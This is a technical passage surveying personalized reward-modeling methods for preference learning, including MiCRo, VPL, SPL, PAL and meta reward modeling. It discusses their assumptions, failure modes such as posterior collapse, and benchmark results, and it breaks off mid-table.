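Shen and colleagues designed MiCRo for datasets without annotator IDs. They assume that each of K groups accounts for at least a share ρ of the judgements on every prompt, and give a lower bound on the error of a single Bradley–Terry model. The bound rises with ρ, K and the variance between groups.

For one pair, predicting q when a group's true probability is p adds at least 2(p − q)² to that group's loss. A pooled model's extra loss is therefore at least twice the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. In the 70/30 example, this lower bound is 2 × (0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49²) = 0.206, a little below the actual extra loss of 0.241.

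A mixture doesn't automatically remove this error. If it has the right two reward functions but gives them the same weights for everyone, it predicts 69%, just like the pooled model, and has the same loss of 0.619. It does better only if something indicates which function applies. In MiCRo, this information first comes from the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k(x) σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

Each r_k is a linear head on a frozen three-billion-parameter reward model. A small network called a router computes the weights w_k(x) from the prompt. The training loss penalises unequal weights so that no single head gets nearly all the weight.

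In a second stage, the router also reads some context, such as a statement of what the user wants. For each training example, the target weight for head k is proportional to

w_k · p_k^(1/τ)

where p_k is the probability that the head gave to the actual choice, and τ is now a temperature setting. With τ = 1, this is the membership calculation from EM. Two equally weighted heads with p_k of 0.9 and 0.2 would get new weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A smaller τ shifts more of the weight to the better head. The router learns to predict these targets from the prompt and context, so it can handle a new user who supplies context but no choices.

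Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets. HelpSteer2 has ratings of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. In RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), each pair of responses comes with two criteria, each favouring a different response. The researchers turned the ratings for each quality or criterion into binary choices and pooled them. They then trained the router on 50 examples with context for each quality or criterion.

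| | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Larger model trained on over 500,000 detailed labels | 71.1% | 84.0% |

On RPR, most of the gain came from the mixture rather than the context. The single model did badly there partly because its training data contained many contradictory choices. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on preference-700K, a large general dataset, the single model scored 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo scored 81.1%.

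The hidden groups in these tests are criteria rather than people. MiCRo's loss treats every judgement separately, so nothing encourages a head to represent one person's choices across different prompts. If two people give opposite answers to the same prompt, the router can tell the two people apart only by their context.

### Sparse reward experts

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined what MiCRo's heads, which they call experts, learn. They trained models with five experts on Reddit questions from four subject areas, without labels for the areas. MiCRo's router gave all five experts almost exactly equal weights on every prompt, as its penalty encourages.

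They kept MiCRo's architecture but used three different penalties. One concentrates each prompt's weight on a few experts. Another spreads the average weight evenly over a batch of prompts, because otherwise the router can send everything to one expert. The last reduces the correlation between the experts' reward gaps. Of the 50 prompts that most strongly activated each expert, 84.8% came from that expert's main subject area, compared with 50.3% for MiCRo. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.2%.

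This specialisation made the model easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues trained the models on preference-700K, froze the experts, and updated only the router with 50 examples for each of seven RPR criteria. The sparse model rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, while MiCRo rose from 43.9% to 53.3%. A single reward model scored 45% in this test but 80% in Shen and colleagues' version, probably because theirs included the criterion in the prompt, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

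Wang and colleagues also adapted the models to five simulated PersonalLLM users, with 50 choices from each:

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 92.4% | – |
| MiCRo | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Ensemble of 20 reward models, reweighted for each user | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Sparse experts | 91.6% | 94.1% |

MiCRo got 0.9 points worse after adaptation, but with only five users, that could easily be chance. The test was also easy because each pair contained a user's highest- and lowest-ranked responses. A model with no information about the user was right 92% of the time. The sparse model's gain of 2.5 points partly makes up for its lower starting point. Its advantage also depends on the training data. After training on comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the reweighted ensemble reached 80.0% on RPR and the sparse model 79.2%.

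The experts represent types of request rather than groups of people. A language model described what the prompts for each expert had in common, typically with phrases such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and "asks for personal advice or recommendations". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a router that sees only the prompt can show where an expert is useful, but not how the expert judges responses. Reweighting such experts helps a user whose tastes resemble the judgements people make on some type of request, but helps less when the user disagrees with other people about the same request.

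### Matching the votes without finding the groups

Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous data can't reveal the true groups. They look instead for any set of reward functions that reproduces how people vote, a property they call pairwise calibration. Each function r_k has a weight α_k and casts its whole vote for the response it scores higher. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

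p̂(x, A, B) = Σ_k α_k · 1[r_k(x, A) > r_k(x, B)]

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this prediction and the true share is at most ε. For a 69/31 split between A and B, a set is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.69 to a function that favours A and weight 0.31 to one that favours B.

A small number of reward functions can give good calibration. If a developer could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would keep the error to at most 0.01, or a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points. Finding the functions from vote shares is much harder. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time), even for one prompt with exact vote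 shares.

Their practical method builds the set one function at a time. The first reward model learns to match the vote shares, each later one learns from the remaining error, and the method readjusts all the weights after each addition. It needs no annotator IDs, but it needs several votes on each pair. The three human datasets they used averaged 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair.

On these datasets and PersonalLLM, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function that assigns its whole vote to one response. This baseline is weak, since such a function has a squared error of 0.31² = 0.096 on a 69/31 split. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 69% directly and have no error on that pair. The set adds several distinct reward functions, each of which can train its own policy. A developer could show users answers from all the policies, pick one policy at random,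 or choose the one that best fits a user's stated preferences. The last option again requires conditioning on the user, because calibration doesn't determine which function suits which person.

A model that matches how a population splits on every pair can also still get the shares wrong when people choose among three or more responses. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50 and B is nobody's favourite. If the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B instead, every pair still splits 50/50, but A is nobody's favourite.

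## Can a model infer a hidden user variable from a few choices?

Poddar and colleagues' Variational Preference Learning (VPL) replaces a mixture model's fixed set of groups with a continuous latent vector z for each user. It trains a network to infer z from the user's choices.

The idea is to update probabilities after each choice. Suppose someone from the 70/30 population compares several pairs on which the two groups differ as they do on A and B. At first, the chance that this person belongs to the smaller group is 30%, and the chance that they will pick A is 69%. If they pick B, the chance that they belong to the smaller group rises to 77%, and the chance that they pick A next falls to 36%. After a second B, these chances are 96% and 22%. This calculation is easy because the groups and their preferences are known, whereas VPL has to learn from data both how preferences vary and how choices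 reveal them.

### How VPL works

VPL has two parts, an encoder that infers z and a reward model that uses it. To score a new response for a user, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt and response in the user's earlier comparisons into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector per comparison.
3. An attention layer combines these vectors and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in z.
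4. The method draws z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
5. The reward model receives z and the embedding of the new response, and returns r(x, y, z).

The developer has to know which choices came from the same person, but the encoder doesn't need names or demographics. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to repeat each training comparison four or eight times, with a different selection of the person's other choices each time.

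Training adjusts both parts together to maximise

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β D(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

Here C is the set of earlier choices, and q(z | C) is the encoder's distribution for this user. The prior p(z) is the distribution assumed before seeing any choices, usually a standard normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each number. The first term is the log-probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice, averaged over draws of z. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets its weight. For one number in z and a standard normal prior,

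D = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, and 2.32 when μ = 2 and s = 0.5, so the penalty is large for a confident and unusual inference about a user.

With β = 1, the expression is called the evidence lower bound. The "evidence" is the probability of the choice averaged over every z the prior could produce, and the expression never exceeds the logarithm of that probability. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each training user as an exact point. It also keeps the vectors in a known region, so a developer can rescale the rewards to make them comparable between users, then draw z from the prior to train a policy that works for many possible users.

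### Robots and simulated users

Poddar and colleagues first tested VPL on simulated robots whose users wanted different things. The robots had to reach a user's preferred goal in a maze, put a box in one of two places, move a bowl to one of five places in a house, or sort kitchen objects by material or by function. Policies trained on a pooled reward model went to the wrong goal in the maze and followed the majority's preference for where to put the bowl. VPL's policies succeeded more often in all four tasks. In the maze, they did about as well as a policy given the user's true goal. VPL also did better than the pooled model with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users in the bowl task.

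Because the encoder returns a distribution, VPL can estimate which questions would reveal the most about z. It samples many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, from four patterns for two questions to 256 for eight. It then keeps the set whose answers would be most informative on average. The paper's main text reports that this halves the number of questions needed, but its appendix reports a reduction from eight to about two. VPL selects the questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same ones, whereas PReF chooses each question based on the previous answers. Poddar and colleagues tested this selection method only on robot tasks.

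For language, they used UltraFeedback-P and a version of Pets in which cat and dog lovers alike rank birds first and rabbits last. These are the accuracies with reward models based on GPT-2:

| | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback-P, two users | UltraFeedback-P, four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
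| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama-2-7B, VPL reached 76.4% on the two-user data, compared with 47.2% for the pooled model. When all the training data came from a single user, both scored about 77%, so VPL's added components did not hurt performance.

Inferring the user is unusually easy in the two-user test because the users disagree on every pair, so a single earlier choice identifies the user. The earlier choices also came from a fixed pool of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2, so the encoder could learn which answer to each question belongs to which user. VPL still beat the other methods when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the earlier choices. This is plausible because a majority vote over eight such choices would identify the right user 93% of the time.

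The hyperparameter table in the paper's appendix also shows that β was 0 for UltraFeedback-P. With no penalty for moving away from the prior, the encoder can make s arbitrarily small. The best-known language result for VPL therefore shows that an encoder can recognise a user from a few choices, but it doesn't test the full variational method.

### Posterior collapse

Training can fail when the penalty is on. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every user. Variational autoencoders, on which VPL is modelled, were already known to fail in this way.

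The reward model receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict any preference that most people share. Early in training, z is noisy, so a powerful reward model can lower its loss faster by using the text alone. Once it ignores z, the prediction term no longer depends on z, and only the penalty affects the encoder. The penalty is lowest when μ = 0 and s = 1 for everyone, so training moves the encoder there. By then z is random noise, and using it would not improve the reward model's predictions. Kim and Kim observed this collapse, in which the encoder's outputs carried some information at first and then drifted to the prior. Replacing z with random noise in the collapsed model made almost no difference to the predictions.

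In the 70/30 example, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of revealing a person's group. A vector that reveals the group lowers the prediction loss by 0.241 per choice on average, but distinguishing the two groups requires an average divergence of at least 0.611, the entropy of a 70/30 split. VPL adds the whole divergence penalty, weighted by β, to the average loss on one choice, so revealing the group lowers the total loss only if β is below about 0.39. If the loss instead summed over a person's choices and applied the penalty once, three choices would be enough for revealing the group to lower the total loss at β = 1.

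Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered the second situation in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. In federated learning, each user's data stay on their own device, and a device with few choices has too little prediction loss to offset the penalty. One of their remedies randomly switches off the base language model's own preference scores during training, which forces the model to use z. Another replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other users' distributions.

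A large β can't be the whole explanation, though. Kim and Kim used values from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, and VPL still collapsed. In one case, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at one ten times larger. The optimiser may be one reason. It is a version of Adam, which rescales gradients, so even a tiny penalty can move the encoder quickly when nothing opposes it.

### Reversing the choices

To check whether an encoder was working, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each Pets user's earlier comparisons, creating an imaginary user with opposite preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder had collapsed, and the swap hardly changed its output. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the encoder had not collapsed, and the swap flipped the sign of μ while leaving s almost unchanged. This makes sense if μ represents what the user prefers and s represents how much the choices reveal.

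Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. It adds three components to VPL:

- A guidance loss rewards the encoder for giving opposite means and matching variances to a user and their reversed copy. With ℓ = log s², the loss is ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)), where cos measures whether two vectors point the same way and η sets the balance.
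- A normalising flow, a series of reversible transformations, turns the encoder's normal distribution into one that can be lopsided or have several peaks. The encoder also outputs a vector c, and SPL splits it into ½(c − c_swap), which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and ½(c + c_swap), which doesn't. Only the first part can shift z, and only the second can stretch it.
- Adaptive conditioning uses z to rescale and shift the response's embedding. In VPL, z is just an additional input. In SPL, it can have a large effect when it is informative and a small one when it isn't.

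Kim and Kim counted a dimension of z as active if its mean varied noticeably between test users. The results below are averages of three runs with β = 0.000003:

| | Two types of user: accuracy | Active dimensions | Four types of user: accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, pooled | 62.25% | – | 57.07% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VPL | 62.37% | 88% | 57.03% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SPL | 63.28% | 93% | 61.56% | 82% |
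| Llama-3.1-8B, pooled | 62.59% | – | 57.40% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VPL | 62.66% | 91% | 57.14% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPL | 63.71% | 97% | 62.21% | 96% |

On the four-type data, VPL collapsed completely and performed like a pooled model, while SPL gained 4.5 to 5 points. On the two-type data, SPL gained only about one point, and VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model even though most of its dimensions were active. Active dimensions show only that the encoder's output varies between users, and that variation may not be useful.

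The two-type results are very different from the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported, but the datasets also differ. Kim and Kim's pooled model could not have scored 62% if two equally common users disagreed on every pair. Their version of the data must therefore contain many pairs on which the users agree, which leaves less for z to explain.

No single component is enough. With the 8B model and four types of user, the flow alone reached 59.1%, and the guidance loss and adaptive conditioning together reached 56.9% without it. The flow combined with either of the other two reached 62.1%, nearly the same as all three. Adaptive conditioning mattered more with unreliable users. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, the 3B model scored 61.4% with it and 58.1% without it, although 80% of the dimensions were still active.

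All these users are simulated, and reversing a user's choices may make more sense for them than for real people. Many real choices reflect standards that nearly everyone shares, such as a preference for relevant answers. Reversing those choices would describe someone who prefers irrelevant answers, so a vector that flips sign when the choices are reversed may mix shared standards with personal taste.

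### Learning from an anonymous crowd

VPL requires data that shows which choices came from the same person, and many datasets don't record this. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for robot control that can work without annotator IDs. Users compare trajectories (recordings of what a robot did).

The method first trains an encoder that turns each trajectory into a vector. In the anonymous version, the encoder receives copies of a trajectory with different parts hidden. It learns to give copies of the same trajectory similar vectors and different trajectories dissimilar ones. In the version with annotator IDs, it learns to give similar vectors to two trajectories chosen by the same annotator and a more distant vector to one chosen by someone else.

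The method then subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's in every comparison. The principal components of these differences, along with their opposites, become the functions in a reward basis. A new user makes some choices, and the weight on direction w_i is proportional to

exp(average of log σ(w_i · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))))

where φ is the trajectory's vector and the average is over the user's choices. Directions that predict those choices well get more weight.

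This avoids the problem that anonymous choices can't reveal hidden groups, without solving it. The anonymous encoder never uses the crowd's choices. Reversing a choice only changes the sign of a difference, which has little effect on the principal directions if the crowd is evenly divided. The crowd data therefore mostly show how trajectories vary, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new user.

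Kalra and colleagues tested both versions on simulated users who each cared about one objective. These are the accuracies on choices they had held back:

| Task | Pooled | VPL | New method, with IDs | New method, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching one of four goals | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Controlling a humanoid | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
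| Kitchen, two possible tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen, three possible tasks | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Kitchen, four possible tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

The anonymous version predicts choices well, but its rewards are much less useful for training a robot than those from the version with IDs. In the kitchen with four tasks, policies trained with IDs completed the user's preferred task 66% of the time, compared with 10% for VPL and 5% for the anonymous version. With two tasks, the anonymous version still reached only 33%, slightly below VPL's 36%. A reward function can rank most recorded trajectories correctly and still give the wrong rewards for the behaviour a policy needs to learn.

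The evaluation also puts VPL at a disadvantage. VPL was less accurate than the pooled model in five of the six tasks, which suggests that it trained badly, since it should have been able to match that model by ignoring z. On the humanoid task, VPL inferred z from one comparison at a time, while the new method used 250. Kalra and colleagues limited VPL to one because larger sets led to what they call posterior collapse. Their appendix says the encoder produced invalid numbers, which is a numerical failure rather than the drift to the prior that Kim and Kim observed.

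### Values, topic or style?

Even an informative z might not represent a person's values. When people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the text of a comparison can reveal something about them whichever response they choose. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised subjects and also prefer detailed, technical answers. An encoder could learn to detect medical text, and the reward model could learn to favour detail whenever the encoder detects it. This would predict the experts' choices well, but it would also favour technical answers for a worried patient who asks medical questions. Assigning prompts at random removes the correlation between who people are and what they ask about.

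One way to limit this problem is to give the encoder the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings, as Koo and colleagues do. If both answers score 5 for medical content, but the chosen one scores 2 for detail and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 0 for medical content and 1 for detail. Lee and colleagues keep both the difference and the average, so their encoder can still use the topic. Another problem with Koo and colleagues' design is that their formula adds an adjustment based only on z to the scores of options A and B. For a given z, this adjustment can favour the first or second position but not a type of answer.

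Swapping histories between users is a common check on whether a model uses the user information it is conditioned on, but it usually changes the topic as well. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect in a language model that categorised news articles using eight vectors summarising a user's history. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history, 69.2% with a random user's, and 78.4% with an artificial history made from other people's articles but matched for category and similar in text. Swapping in a random user's history therefore lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the drop was only 0.9 points when the topics matched. For users who weren't in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar real user's was too small to distinguish from zero. Topic matters more for categorising news than for scoring responses,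 but topic differences could also make this check misleading for a reward model.

In another swap test, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and other methods on choosing the best of 64 texts for a user. Giving each user someone else's fitted parameters or past choices changed the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. This result gives no evidence that the personal information helped, but the score measured word overlap with a reference text, so it might have missed some real differences in taste.

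Several tests could distinguish a vector that encodes topic from one that encodes preference:

| Test | If z encodes only topic | If z encodes a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse all the choices but keep the text | z hardly changes | z changes substantially |
| Use the history of someone who asks about the same topics but makes different choices | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
| Infer z from choices on one topic and predict choices on another | The gain over a pooled model disappears | Some of the gain remains |
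| Give everyone the same prompts and responses | The gain disappears | The gain remains |

The two-user version of UltraFeedback-P meets the last condition because both users judge the same pairs. VPL's gain there must come from the users' choices, though z could represent something superficial that correlates with those choices, such as a preference for longer answers.

Separating style from values requires more carefully constructed pairs. A developer could write some pairs of answers that take opposite positions on a moral question but have the same length, tone and level of detail, and other pairs that take the same position in different styles. If z is inferred only from the second kind of pair, it shouldn't predict choices on the first kind unless style and values are correlated in that population. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) suggests a way to check existing data. It builds a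 profile of the topics each user asks about and a vector describing their writing style. A developer could predict z from these two descriptions, subtract the prediction, and test whether the remainder still helps predict the choices of users who weren't in the training data.

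## How many judgements does each design need from a person?

A conditioned reward model uses judgements for three purposes, and a design can need many for one and few for another. The shared part, such as an encoder or a reward basis, learns from everyone's judgements together. The model also learns what is particular to each known user, whose judgements are in the training data. For a new user, who arrives after training, the shared part stays fixed and the model infers the user's preferences from a few choices, which is called few-shot adaptation.

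A method that works well for known users may do worse for new ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, 1,000 simulated PersonalLLM users supplied 45 comparisons each for training, and another 1,000 supplied nine each afterwards. PReF, which fits each user's weights on a reward basis, predicted 94.4% of the known users' choices and 81.1% of the new users'. A pooled model predicted about 90% for both groups.

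### Why sharing saves data

Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly each user prefers short answers. An estimate from five of a user's own judgements is about the right person but very noisy. The average over all users is precise but ignores the person. Shrinkage combines the two:

estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (population average), where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of judgements from the user, and k is the noise variance of a single judgement divided by the variance between users. With k = 20, the expected squared errors are as follows, with the variance between users set to 1:

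| Judgements from the user | Weight on the user's own average | Error, population average | Error, user's own average | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With five judgements, relying on the user's own data alone is four times worse than ignoring the user. The combined estimate is better than either at every n, provided that k is right. The developer has to estimate k from many users, because it depends on how much people differ.

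The value of k varies greatly between populations. In the 70/30 population, people pick A with probability 0.9 or 0.2, so the variance between people is 0.103 and the average noise variance of a choice is 0.111. That makes k about 1.1, and a single choice gets a weight of 0.48. If half the population instead picked A with probability 0.7 and the other half with 0.6, k would be 90. The median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons would then get a weight of 0.17, and the median Community Alignment annotator's 67 would get 0.43. Simulated users with opposed preferences resemble the first population, which is one reason few-shot adaptation looks so easy in simulations.

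Several conditioned designs already use some form of shrinkage, such as PReF's penalty on large weights and VPL's divergence penalty. Neither penalty estimates k directly, so the strength of the shrinkage depends on a setting the developer chooses.

### A test with PRISM ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the formula to real people. Raj first trained a pooled reward model with seven billion parameters on PRISM comparisons. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj then fitted a line that converts the model's reward into that person's rating on PRISM's scale:

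rating = slope × reward + offset

The offset captures how generous a person's ratings are, and the slope captures how many points they give for an extra unit of reward. Raj estimated the noise and the variance between people from the data and shrank each person's slope and offset towards the population values. This is an empirical-Bayes method, meaning that it learns the strength of the shrinkage from the data. These are the typical errors (root mean squares) on ratings that Raj had held back:

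| | Error in rating points | Change from the population line |
|---|---|---|
| Population line | 25.52 | – |
| Each person's own line | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Each person's line after shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Shrinkage adds little here because most participants supplied plenty of ratings, but it helps much more when ratings are scarce. People's own lines needed 20 ratings to match the population line, while the shrunken lines beat it with five. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the population line. That couldn't happen on average if the estimated variances were right, so three ratings are presumably too few for the method's assumptions to hold. Raj recommends using the population line until a user has given five ratings. Even with all the data, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants.

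The result supports the arithmetic of shrinkage, but it doesn't show that five judgements reveal which responses a person prefers. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and that part of the gain appears even when the rewards are shuffled at random. Offsets cancel in comparisons and a positive slope never reverses a preference, so accuracy on comparisons was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. The Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Five ratings out of 100 also give more information than five choices between two responses.

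### How many people does the shared part need?

Chen and colleagues derived a bound for PAL, which builds each user's ideal point from K shared prototypes. Let D be the length of the embedding, N the number of users in training and m the number of comparisons from each. Without constants and logarithms, the excess loss for known users is at most

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

The numerator is the number of parameters the model has to learn: D² for the shared map, D for each prototype and K weights for each user. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. Once N is at least about D², the bound simplifies to √(K/m), so the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with K. Without the prototypes, that number would grow with D, which is usually hundreds or thousands of times larger than K.

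That condition on N is hard to meet. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the size BERT produces, D² is about 590,000, while PRISM has 1,500 users. With 1,500 users, the shared map alone adds D²/N, or about 393, to the number of comparisons needed from each person, far more than a K of two or three. The bound describes the worst case, so PAL may need many fewer comparisons in practice, but the bound doesn't show that a few per person are enough on existing datasets.

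For new users, the bound is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m)

The first term measures how well the shared part suits people outside the training data. It depends on the number of people in that data but not on how many comparisons each one made. This gives a developer with a fixed budget who wants to serve new users a reason to recruit more people instead of asking the same people more questions.

Both bounds assume that the shared map is linear, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the two responses in every comparison are independent random points on a sphere. Real responses to the same prompt are much more alike. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, new users needed about 40 comparisons to reach nearly the same accuracy as known users. On the TL;DR data with simulated preferences for long or short summaries, they needed 20.

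In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how much users have to differ for a shared reward basis to be learnable. In the main setting, a system serves a fixed set of users, observes a choice, refits its model, and then favours the responses the model currently scores highest. Regret is the reward that users lose when the model's top-ranked response isn't their true favourite.

Suppose the basis covers formality and length. If all users want the two in equal proportion, their choices reveal only the sum of the features, but if some care only about formality and others only about length, their choices reveal both. Kang requires that users' weights cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change somebody's best response. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, Kang proves that it grows at least as fast as the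 logarithm of the number of rounds. When the model learns from stored comparisons, each tenfold reduction in regret takes the same number of additional comparisons.

The theorems assume that the basis has the right form and that, for each prompt, every user has one response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption is strong, since many pairs of real responses are nearly tied. It may also make the diversity condition redundant. That condition fails only if two possible sets of reward functions give nearly identical rewards but have different best responses, which the fixed margin seems to rule out. The diversity condition isn't among the listed assumptions of the theorem about stored comparisons.

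Kang tested the theory only in simulation. Ten users made 400,000 comparisons in total, an average of 40,000 each. Most of the regret came early in the run, but bounded total regret at that scale is little evidence of how well the method would work for someone who makes 19 comparisons. The theorems also don't cover new users, for whom a lack of diversity would do the most harm. For example, a newcomer who cares only about length gains nothing from a basis that captures only the sum of length and formality.

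### Adapting to new users

One way to reduce what new users must supply is to train the model for adaptation itself. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this with Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), a reward basis in which every user begins with the same learned weights. Training repeats two steps:

1. Take a small part of a user's choices and adjust the starting weights by one step to fit them.
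2. Test the adjusted weights on the user's other choices, then change the starting weights and the basis functions to improve that result.

The second step gives more influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly. Every user starts from the same weights and moves only a short distance from them. This works much like shrinkage, because a user with little data stays close to the starting point.

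Lee and colleagues' reward-basis method, variational reward factorization (VRF), uses an encoder that weights the evidence from each choice by its certainty. Its prior is a mixture built from the shared basis functions, so the estimate for a user with little data stays near patterns common in the population.

Both teams tested their methods on new users, using PRISM and the real judgements in TL;DR. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly. GPO is Zhao and colleagues' transformer, which takes examples of past choices as input.

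| | PersonalLLM, simulated users (Lee and colleagues) | TL;DR, real people (Lee and colleagues) | PRISM, real people (Lee and colleagues) | TL;DR, real people (Cai and colleagues) | PRISM, real people (Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from each new user | 9 | 50 | About 10 | 50 | About three conversations |
| Pooled | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| GPO | – | – | – | 68.6 | 64.2 |
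| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| PReF | 81.1 | – | – | – | – |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | – | – | – | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| MRM | – | – | – | 69.5 | 64.9 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | – | – |

With real people, the new methods beat the pooled model by 0.7 to 2 points. The older methods often did worse than the pooled model. All four did worse on PersonalLLM, even though its users are simulated and should be easy to personalise for. Nine choices were evidently too few to fit PReF's weights.

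The MRM row shows results with embeddings from the first version of the Skywork reward model, which most of the rival methods also use. Cai and colleagues highlight results with a newer version, which are 0.3 points higher on both datasets, but those results reflect both the method and the better embeddings.

On PRISM, removing MRM's learned starting point lowers accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Removing the extra influence for hard-to-predict users lowers it to 64.5%, and replacing the basis with a single adaptable network lowers it to 63.8%. Using more than two basis functions made little difference.

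It is less clear how much MRM adapts to individuals. In the published PRISM settings, it adapts to each user with one step of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, which moves each weight by about 0.001. Unless the basis functions produce very large scores, all users end up with almost the same reward function, and the gain comes mostly from better shared training.

VRF's results raise a similar doubt. Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from each new PRISM user between one and nine. VRF was the most accurate at every number, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with only one comparison. One choice by a real person reveals very little about their tastes, so much of that lead probably comes from the shared part as well.

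The older methods also ranked differently in the two teams' tests. On PRISM, PAL was the best of them in Lee and colleagues' test and the worst in Cai and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Cai and colleagues trained most methods on fixed embeddings from a much larger reward model, so the ranking evidently depends on the base model and the tuning.

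The results from Cai and colleagues may contain an error. They followed LoRe's choice of datasets and embeddings. If they also reused its released code, the preprocessing bug that Eldagla and colleagues reported could affect every method they compared that uses the embeddings, including the pooled model. Lee and colleagues divided the TL;DR labelers in the same way but trained on the text itself, and they don't mention using LoRe's code.

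### Six methods at similar sizes

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) controls better for model size in its comparison. PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe use the same frozen embeddings and have about 2.8 million parameters each. GPO keeps its standard transformer, and SynthesizeMe uses an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge, so neither matches the others in size.

The task was to choose the best of 64 generated explanations of why a product or place suits a user. The users were real reviewers on Amazon, Yelp and Google, but they never compared any responses. For up to eight of each user's past reviews, software treated the candidate with more word overlap with the review as the preferred one. These are the average overlap scores of the chosen explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

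| | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
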